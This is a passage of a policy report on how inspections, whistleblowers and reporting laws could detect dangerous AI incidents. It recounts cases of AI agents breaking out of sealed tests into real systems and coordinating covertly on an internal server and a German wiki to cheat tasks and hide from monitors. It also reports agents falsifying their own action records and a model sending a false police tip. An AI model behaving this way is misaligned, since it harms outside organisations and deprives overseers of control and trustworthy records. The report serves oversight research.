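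| Dates unclear: Meta's and Google's models enter other companies' systems | Unclear | Press, August and September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. Its own security monitoring had detected the break-in. The company reconstructed what the agents did from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model the agents were using.

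While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, its agents broke into Hugging Face to get help with the test. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. According to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face announced it.

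Even then, OpenAI took four days to realise that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. OpenAI made the connection when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

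OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- On May 13, agents that were supposed to work separately began using an internal server as a message board.
- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
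- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and shut it down. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board.
- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

A team knew about the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, so a protected tip could have helped. A tip to a manager would have told OpenAI what part of the company already knew, but an outside office with technical experts might have taken a report more seriously. Still, an engineer in May would have struggled to show that notes on a server threatened a catastrophe as California law defines it.

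Fifty-nine days passed between the first notes and the break-in, about as long as the two-month training run, so a yearly inspection would again have had only about a 13 percent chance of catching the problem in time. Resident assessors who read the agents' records would have had a far better chance, but OpenAI did not announce its first embedded assessments until November.

OpenAI brought in outsiders afterwards. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly to fill gaps in the records that the team had pointed out,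 so even a short inspection improved the evidence.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the events of May, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The report therefore describes what the agents did in great detail but cannot explain why the company let the tests continue after its own staff had seen warning signs. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion. In October OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

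In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The changes were small, but they mean that inspectors who rely on such records need a copy that the models cannot alter.

### The German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an independent researcher, were searching the internet for signs of stray AI agents. On DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents that were trading ways to cheat on tasks and hide from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), made the discovery public on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

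The wiki's moderator, who was outside OpenAI, began deleting the agents' pages in June, more than two months before the public heard about them. But a moderator who finds strange pages may be unable to tell which company is responsible, or whether any company is.

It is unclear whether OpenAI missed the wiki or kept quiet about it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that OpenAI failed to notice the pages, since outside researchers found them and none of the monitoring in place did. But Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The researchers also saw the agents' activity stop abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which is hard to explain if nobody there knew. Four people told Reuters that attempts inside the company to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied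 that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

If Reuters' sources are right, this is the clearest case in the table for protecting tips. Several employees knew, and some were willing to talk to a journalist. A secure government office could have heard from them in August. That was too late to prevent the takeover, but the authorities would have learned of it while they were still trying to understand the Hugging Face incident. After that incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

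Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more by giving Von Arx and Byrd's data to an AI agent and having it look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. They found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were small, many were unconfirmed, and nobody could tell which company's agents were behind most of them. This kind of search needs no permission from a developer, but it can only find agents that leave traces in public.

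### What companies found in their own records

Anthropic looked for similar incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three intrusions by the following day. It told the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's automatic security removed it about an hour later.

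A tip could not have exposed these intrusions sooner, because apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about them. But the evidence was in the company's records, and an inspector who asked whether any sealed test had reached the internet might have found it months earlier. Random sampling works much better for common failures than for rare ones like these, which require a targeted search. The three intrusions involved six of 141,006 test runs, so an inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing even one of the six. For an even chance, the inspector would have had to read about 15,000.

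Staff found the fourth intrusion, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR. An inspection that makes a company organize its records can therefore expose a problem before the inspectors have read anything.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of what had happened. In July, it described the first three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who relied on its first account would have underestimated the problem for six weeks.

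In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

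The police had the evidence as soon as the false tip arrived, but it looked like any other junk message. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because it runs a large technical platform with good security. Most injured parties will be less equipped to notice, like the police or the wiki's moderator. Regular checks of what Anthropic's models were doing online could have found the false tip within days, but a yearly inspection would probably have found it later than the company did.

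Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have had the same kind of failure, so one careless team is unlikely to be the cause.

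The 2025 espionage case was different because the danger came from customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's threat intelligence team detected in mid-September that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude for spying. A company's own monitoring is best suited to this kind of event because it can track customers' use as it happens. Employees outside the monitoring team would rarely see such use, and an inspector would have had to be looking at those accounts at the right time.

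### Insiders and outside assessors

Insiders first revealed two of the events, and both concerned how a company made a decision. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that employees said the company had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. A scheduled yearly inspection would have had about a 2 percent chance of falling in that week. An employee with whistleblower protection could have sent a tip during the week, but no American authority then had the power to postpone the launch.

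The Financial Times published a similar story in April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. People familiar with the tests said that some testers had less than a week to check o3. This time the story appeared a few days before the release, so a faster tip would have made little difference. OpenAI released the model anyway, which shows that a journalist can publish a warning in time and still be unable to make a company act on it.

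An outside assessor was the first to notice only one of the events, which happened during the assessor's own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the institute reported the model's unauthorised actions on August 4. The institute was well placed to notice these actions because it was running the test, and neither a tip nor another inspection would probably have revealed them sooner. So far, no assessor working inside a developer is publicly known to have been the first to discover an event like those in the table, although assessors have found weaknesses in the monitoring meant to detect such events.

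### Laws that require companies to report incidents

An authority can also learn of a dangerous event if the law makes the company report it. The European Union has the broadest duty of this kind. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to object.

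The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report the most severe incidents, five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The EU's AI Act itself doesn't specify a number of days.

OpenAI filed a report about the wiki incident, but the European Commission would not say when. A report in August would have informed the AI Office before the public knew, whereas one filed after Reuters' story would have given the authorities nothing that they could not have read in the news. TNW also points out that nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm to the wiki, so it is unclear whether any of the reporting deadlines applied. The reporting duty may not fully cover the Hugging Face incident either, because it applies to models on the market and OpenAI said that an internal research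 model was mainly responsible.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules may not cover alarming behaviour that a developer sees in a test.

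California's SB 53 comes closer, but most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might argue that this includes agents that falsified their own records. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover the wiki and Hugging Face incidents.

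All these duties depend on the company noticing an event, deciding that it qualifies and reporting it. Suppose a company notices 60 percent of serious events, counts half of those as reportable and reports 90 percent of the ones it counts. The authority then hears of 27 percent of serious events (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). A large fine for failing to report might raise the 90 percent to 100, but the authority would still hear of only 30 percent. A clearer and broader definition of a reportable event would help more, and so would better monitoring.

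Deadlines have the same weakness, because they generally start when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic did not discover January's intrusion until August, so even a one-day deadline would have left the authorities uninformed for about seven months. Requiring companies to report whatever they find also gives them a reason to look less carefully, unless the law requires them to keep and search records.

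A report also needs a recipient who can investigate. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the Hugging Face incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. OpenAI promised in September to publish its own framework for disclosing such incidents. Koch quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the company's earlier disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

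### Events missing from the record

The table lists only events that have become public. A version compiled on July 1, 2026 would have had no entries for that year, although the January intrusion, the first of the later Claude intrusions and the takeover of the wiki had already happened or begun. Some events from the autumn of 2026 are presumably still hidden. If one event happens every month and takes four months on average to become public, about four are hidden at any time, even if every event eventually becomes public.

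Many smaller incidents are missing too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly went against what their developers or users wanted. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth.

The number of rows for each company is not a reliable measure of its safety. Anthropic appears often partly because it searched 481 million transcripts and published what it found. A developer that kept no records of its tests, or never read them, could have had more intrusions without appearing in the table.

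The table also overrepresents events that affect someone outside the company. Hugging Face could notice a break-in, but nobody outside a developer would notice a skipped test or a poorly guarded copy of a model's weights. Insiders matter most for detecting events like these, but their reports are the hardest to count. An engineer who persuades a manager to run a missing test leaves no public trace, and neither does a confidential tip to California's Attorney General that leads nowhere. Insiders account for two of the table's ten rows, which may greatly understate how often they report problems. The record also cannot show how many insiders kept quiet.

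Outside assessors have had little time to find anything. METR's first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, and METR published its next test of a developer's internal monitoring in October. For most of the period in the table, assessors had no access to the places where these events happened, so the fact that they didn't discover any is very weak evidence about what they could find with better access.

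## What fast development does to each channel

An inspector who visits once a year can find a problem that lasts for years, but an AI developer may train, use and replace a model between two visits. Insiders see these changes as they happen, but they need time to decide that something is wrong, and an authority then needs time to check their claims. The effect of speed is easier to calculate for inspections than for whistleblowing.

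### The wait for an inspector

Suppose inspectors visit every T months, and each visit has a probability d of finding a violation that is still going on. If the violation starts at a random moment, the next visit is T/2 months away on average. Inspectors need 1/d visits on average to find it, so they make 1/d − 1 unsuccessful visits first, and each of these adds T months. The mean detection delay is

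T(1/d − 1/2)

If the visits are random and average one every T months, the mean delay is

T/d

The extra T/2 appears because a violation is more likely to begin in a long gap between visits than in a short one. For yearly visits that find 80 percent of violations, these formulas give the delays of 9 and 15 months mentioned earlier.

On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, the company would release about 22 models in 9 months and 37 in 15 months.

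Counting releases exaggerates how fast the danger changes. Artificial Analysis scored Neon only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on its index of model ability, so an inspector who had examined Carbon thoroughly would already know a good deal about Neon. Releases are also a poor guide to what is happening inside a company. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google still had not released its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to release in June. A delayed model can be in internal use for months, so inspectors may have a lot to examine even when a company is releasing nothing.

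Computing power may be a steadier measure. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount used to train leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 2.8-fold during a nine-month delay. So by the time inspectors found a weakness in a company's security, the models it exposed could be far more capable than the ones it exposed at first.

Inspectors who find 80 percent of violations would have to make 4.5 scheduled visits a year, or 7.5 random ones, to cut the mean delay to two months.

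### Violations that end before anyone arrives

Those formulas assume that a violation lasts until somebody finds it, but a skipped test stops being preventable when the training run ends. If random visits average r a year and the violation window is w years, the chance of catching the violation in progress is

1 − e^(−rdw)

This reaches 50 percent when r is about 0.69/(dw).

| Violation window | Random visits a year for a 50% chance | Random visits a year for a 90% chance |
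|---|---|---|
| Two months | 5 | 17 |
| One month | 10 | 35 |
| Half a month | 21 | 69 |
| One week | 45 | 150 |

Each time faster development halves the window, inspectors have to visit twice as often to keep the same chance of catching a violation. Evenly spaced visits could be slightly less frequent, about 4 a year for the two-month window and 15 for the half-month one, but only if the lab doesn't plan around them. With 15 visits a year, the gap between visits is 24 days, so a lab that knows the schedule could hide a two-week violation between them.

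### How long the work takes

The calculations so far treat an inspection as instantaneous. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, on AI agents inside four companies, gives a better idea of how long a careful one takes. METR assessed the companies from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It then wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft of the public report to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits after they commented. It published the report on May 19, 64 days after the assessment period ended and 92 days after it began.

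The companies could have learned of a problem much earlier from METR's questions or private reports. The 92 days matter to the public and to any authority that has to rely on what an assessor publishes.

METR is trying to make such assessments routine. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whole companies, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment for August to October 2026, about six months after the first. At that interval, assessors who found 80 percent of lasting problems each time would take 4.5 months on average to find one, and the public would learn of it about two months later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically suits the risk of misalignment much better than assessing a single model when it is released. Periodic assessments are also more practical when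 development is fast, since assessors do not have to start again with every new model.

A longer inspection also has to begin earlier to stop a violation. A six-week rapid review can stop a two-month violation only if it begins in the first 19 days, and an even chance of that requires about 17 random visits a year instead of 5. An eight-week review has to begin in the first five days, and an even chance of that requires more than 60 visits a year.

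Europe's rules on testing before release face similar pressure. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model. Four models in seven weeks would need 16 weeks of evaluation, so on average more than two evaluations would have to run at once. The code does not require an outside evaluator for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That saves work on small updates, provided the comparison is right.

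### Standards and tests that go out of date

Inspectors also need a standard to compare a company with. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, write that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". One reason is that people find new ways to use a model after the standard is written. Until early 2023, evaluators were right to assume that a text model could not carry out long projects. Then AutoGPT and similar programs connected several copies of a model so that they could pursue a plan in many steps. Another reason is that other technology improves. A model that is harmless in biologists' hands today may become dangerous when someone releases better software for designing organisms.

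The threats an inspector should look for can change just as quickly. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it described a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Inspectors following an audit plan written in August would have been looking for the wrong kind of attack by November.

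Test sets become less useful in two ways. Questions can leak to the developer, which may then train on them or favour versions of a model that do well on them. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing. A test can also become too easy. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced three of the tests in its index because the best models were getting nearly everything right.

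Inspectors can treat a model's failure on a hacking test as some evidence that it is not yet dangerous. Once every new model passes, they lose that evidence and have to judge the company's safeguards instead, which is usually harder.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that keeps audit standards up to date, as similar bodies do in aviation, nuclear power and accounting. They want auditors to examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product. A board could update a standard much faster than a legislature, but constant revision makes it harder to say what the rule was on a given day. Singer and colleagues also warn that governments risk entrenching policies that do not work if they act too early.

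A law can reduce this conflict by setting a fixed duty and letting the board choose the method. It might require a test of hacking ability before each stage of training, using whichever test the board currently recommends. A lab that ran no test would then be breaking the law, no matter how often the board changed its recommendation. It would stay just as easy to tell whether a lab had tested its model, even as ageing tests made it harder to tell whether the model was dangerous.

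### Too few assessors

Five assessments a year, each the size of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, would need ten people working full time at a single company. Twenty-one assessments a year would need 42 people, and few organisations could supply that many.

Short visits take much less of assessors' time. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days. Twenty-one such visits would take less than two person-years of work, not counting the writing-up. A short visit will miss more, but if d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, inspectors could compensate by visiting twice as often, which would still take a small fraction of the time needed for 21 long assessments. For brief violations that are simple to recognise, frequent light checks are therefore a better use of scarce assessors than occasional deep ones. Long assessments remain necessary for questions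 such as whether training rewards a model for deception, which nobody could answer in six days.

Assessors can also share the work with IT auditors. Gomez and colleagues note that examining a model requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce, while people with standard IT audit training can check much of what surrounds the model, including logs and access controls. An IT auditor could discover that a lab had not run a promised test, even if only a specialist could have interpreted the result.

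The staff being inspected also limit how often inspections can happen. According to Gomez and colleagues, formal audits more than once a year are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries, because each one takes weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up. Twenty-one visits a year would mean one every two and a half weeks, often involving the safety researchers who are supposed to be testing the models.

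### How speed affects insiders

An engineer on a training run doesn't have to wait for an inspection and may see the test results, or notice that there aren't any, on the day they are due. But much of the delay in a tip comes from people deciding whether to report, and faster computers don't shorten that.

In the example of the two-month run, the engineer noticed the missing tests in the second week, but the agency confirmed her account only after seven weeks. If the same run had taken two weeks, it would have ended at about the time she first asked her manager. She might also reasonably want legal advice, and Kodama and Chen's guide for staff at AI companies suggests consulting a lawyer before making a disclosure. This is sensible, but it could use up several days of a short violation window.

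Fast development also makes it harder to recognise a violation. When a team changes its tests every few weeks, it may have skipped a missing test or replaced it with a better one. A company may also revise a threshold that a model was about to cross. It could be correcting an honest mistake or avoiding having to stop, and an engineer who sees only the new number can't tell which. Dated records of every change, with reasons, would help her and the agency she reports to.

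Fast development does help insiders in one way, by letting them document a pattern sooner. Within weeks, an insider could see a lab skip its tests in three short runs, which is better evidence than seeing it happen once. A tip about the pattern may come too late for those runs but in time for the fourth. Faster development therefore undermines tips about a single event, such as one dangerous run, more than tips about a company's habits.

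### Fewer human witnesses

A more lasting threat to whistleblowing is that AI systems are taking over research that people used to do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that this could gradually reduce human oversight inside companies without anyone intending it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes several ways this might happen. Companies may employ fewer researchers, staff may give instructions to agents without checking the work, and the results may become too hard for people to follow. In the extreme case, only a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous abilities.

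*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems will produce more work than people can review long before they produce work that experts can't understand. It also quotes research which found that relying on AI impairs people's ability to read code and find errors in it. So an employee might have access to evidence of a violation but never read it, or read it and not notice the violation.

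If each informed insider has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting, cutting their number from five to two lowers the chance of a report from about 10 percent to 4 percent. The remaining two are more likely to be the managers who made the decision.

These are forecasts, and companies have not become short of people so far. Gomez and colleagues report that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. But total staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people understand any one project, and a growing company could run many more projects, each with fewer human witnesses.

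### AI systems as reporters

Agents that do the research will see much of what employees no longer see. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies train these agents to report misconduct they come across in their ordinary work. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to speed up a training system. The agent opens a file listing who has access to the company's computers and finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It then learns that the user made this change, switched off the alerts for unauthorised access and added a route for sending data out of the company. The agent sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing channel without telling the user.

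An AI agent has no salary or visa to lose, and it can search files, messages and logs far faster than a person can. Telling its user about a problem instead of reporting it to someone else would be a mistake if the user were responsible for it.

Developers currently discourage at least some of this behaviour. *ToolAlignBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a scenario in which a finance company hides $847 million of improper revenue and plans to delete the records. The benchmark counts a model as misaligned if it emails a government agency, a journalist or the police. Anthropic has described such reporting by one of its models as unintended, according to *AIs as Whistleblowers*. Developers have good reasons for this caution, and the strongest involve false reports.

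Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, ten of which involve misconduct. If the agents report nine of those ten but wrongly report one innocent task in a thousand, reviewers will receive nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Agents would therefore have to investigate before reporting. In another example from *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. If checks like this eliminated 99 percent of the false reports, about ten would remain, which reviewers could manage.

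Manipulation is harder to deal with. An employee could plant evidence for an agent to find, hoping to ruin a colleague's career, and a company could quietly disable the channel or train its agents to overlook certain projects. An agent could also mislead reviewers for its own purposes. According to the proposal, agents might need private workspaces and reasoning hidden from the suspected user, but these are also convenient places for a misaligned model to scheme. The company's monitors would still have access to both.

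For the same reason, agents may be least reliable when other agents are at fault. The OpenAI agents that used a German wiki to share ways to hide from human monitors would have been poor witnesses against one another. *AIs as Whistleblowers* predicts that AI whistleblowing will help mainly with misconduct by people, at least in the short term.

Trust could suffer too. Staff who know their software may report them could stop putting doubts in writing, which would deprive human whistleblowers and inspectors of evidence. The proposal argues that the added loss of privacy is small because companies already plan to monitor their staff's use of AI closely. The added loss is small in terms of what a company records, but staff may still react differently to a tool that draws conclusions about them.

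*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that would answer some of these objections. An agent could report only through authorised channels. It would normally start with the company's compliance staff, but in urgent cases it could go directly to an independent auditor or regulator. The institution receiving the report would check that the agent had legitimate access to the information and that reliable records did not contradict it. The institution would also replace the reporter's identity with a pseudonym. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the law has not settled who is liable for a wrongful report by a machine, or whether whistleblower protections cover an engineer who builds one.

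A company could start less ambitiously by designing AI systems that refuse to help break agreed rules, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. An agent that refused to start a training run until the required test was complete could prevent the violation without accusing anyone. A dishonest manager could override the agent or use another model, but would have to do so deliberately and might leave a record.

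Reports by AI agents are worth trying inside companies, as leads for a person to check and not as proof of wrongdoing. Companies or assessors can measure how reliable the reports are by planting known violations, as they would to test any other monitor. Until someone has done this at scale, AI agents cannot make up for the loss of human witnesses.

### Inspections that keep pace

An authority can tie inspections to events instead of the calendar. If a developer had to notify the authority before each large training run, inspectors could be there at the start and T would no longer matter. The law already has definitions that such a rule could build on: Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Event-based inspections would become more frequent as development sped up, and their total cost would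 rise. If each of Google's recent releases had triggered an inspection, the autumn's pace would have meant about 30 a year at one company.

Inspections triggered by the use of computing power can miss a model that becomes more dangerous through a short period of further training, because that training can use little computing power. Inspections triggered by a jump in ability avoid this problem but depend on somebody measuring the jump. A lab that skips its hacking tests would not learn that its model had crossed the threshold for inspection, so no inspection would take place. It would be safer to trigger an inspection when a test result is late as well as when it is alarming.

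Continuous access to records shortens the delay most. Gomez and colleagues describe auditing in which software continuously collects and checks evidence, so staff do not have to answer repeated requests for it. Even a daily check with only a 5 percent chance of noticing a violation each time would have a mean delay of 19.5 days under the first formula, compared with nine months for a yearly visit that finds 80 percent of violations. The daily check would also have a 54 percent chance of noticing a violation that lasted 15 days.

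This calculation assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection, which is often untrue. Software may find a missing test result on the first day if it looks for one, but it will never find one if it checks only who copied the weights, however often it runs. Continuous checks therefore need occasional visits from people who look for what the software misses. Gomez and colleagues also note that the records need strong protection and that somebody has to audit the auditing software.

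California uses a method that takes fewer resources. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. This requirement makes companies put their view of the risk in writing regularly, and it covers the stage that outsiders know least about.

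Quarterly summaries are too slow and too dependent on the company to catch a short violation. A two-month run has a one-in-three chance of falling entirely between two summaries, and a half-month run has a five-in-six chance. Even when a summary is due during the run, the company that skipped the test writes it. The summaries are more useful for showing how risks change over time, and an inspector could use them to see what a company believed in March about a problem that became public in July.

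### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

An authority could decide how often to inspect based on how quickly a violation might lead to disaster, instead of choosing a round number such as once a year. The IAEA has long done this for nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary gives a "conversion time" for each material, the time a country would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the country has already built the necessary factories and tested the rest of the weapon.

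*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) lists the IAEA's goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material. These goals applied to countries where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear material or activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
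| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran objects that the goals are too lax for the most dangerous materials, since a country could make the parts in ten days and inspectors might not notice for a month. He adds that even a month would be too short for diplomacy to stop the country. In practice, the agency inspected less often than its goals required, because it lacked resources and member countries resisted.

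His criticism suggests a better rule for AI. Let C be the time from the start of a violation to the point where serious harm becomes possible, L the time inspectors need to reach a finding, and R the time an authority needs to make the company stop. Even if every visit finds the violation, the gap between visits can be no longer than

C − L − R

Inspectors must visit at least every five weeks if a model could become dangerous after eight weeks of further training, a review takes two weeks, and an order to stop takes one. If the review takes nine weeks, no schedule of visits is fast enough. The authority would then do better to speed up the review, or to make the company pass a test before training continues, than to add visits.

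This approach suits training that moves a model gradually towards a known threshold. An authority could check a model that might cross the threshold within weeks far more often than one a generation behind. It could also reward openness, as the IAEA does when it accepts longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. But a late inspection should not count against the company. FDD (2017) notes that a missed IAEA inspection goal is not in itself evidence that a country has diverted nuclear material.

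The comparison fails for theft because a thief needs no conversion time to use a stolen model. Once someone has copied the weights, an inspector can at best confirm the loss, so security has to prevent the theft.

C is also much harder to estimate for AI. The nuclear figures rest on well-understood physics and engineering. Cochran could also check one against history, since American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. No comparable table exists for AI models, and any estimate would shrink as training methods improved. An authority would have to revise its figures every few months, relying largely on the developers' own data.

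It would also have to start work much sooner than the nuclear agency did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that countries took thirteen years after the IAEA's founding to agree on its model for inspections, and proposes trial inspections of data centres as a step towards an AI equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that physical inspections of data centres are already feasible, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Trials could begin before governments agree on a full system, and would give them their first real measurements of L and R.

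## Using insiders' reports to direct inspections

If an engineer reports that nobody has run the promised cyber tests since March 1, inspectors know which project and dates to examine and which test records to look for. They can check her account in a day or two instead of searching a whole company's files. If the logs confirm it, inspectors have evidence for an accusation that managers could otherwise dismiss as a grudge. The inspection can also protect her, because inspectors who visit many projects don't have to reveal that anyone complained about this one.

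### Two inspections of Theranos

The American company Theranos claimed that its small devices could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) a state inspector's routine visit in late 2013. The inspector saw an upstairs laboratory full of ordinary commercial machines and found only minor problems. The company's own devices were in a second laboratory downstairs, which managers had told staff not to enter or leave during the visit.

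Erika Cheung, who worked in Theranos's laboratory, had seen the company's devices fail quality checks. She resigned in April 2014 after about six months. In September 2015, after the company's lawyers sent her a letter threatening legal action, she wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. She said that the devices were unreliable, that Theranos cheated on the tests that check a laboratory's accuracy, and that it had misled the inspector in 2013.

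Federal inspectors arrived unannounced three days later. They found that the devices often failed quality checks, and in January 2016 the agency told Theranos that some of its failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company voided two years of results from the devices, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate that July.

The tip was probably only part of the reason for the different result. The laboratory was due for another regular inspection anyway, and a more careful inspector might have found the second room in 2013. But Cheung could tell the agency what the first inspector had missed and why. The regular schedule also gave her some protection, since a visit that autumn did not prove that anyone had complained.

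The weakness was the seventeen-month delay between Cheung's resignation and her email, during which patients were receiving unreliable results. The inspectors acted quickly, but they could not make up for the time a frightened witness needed to come forward.

### When to monitor and when to investigate

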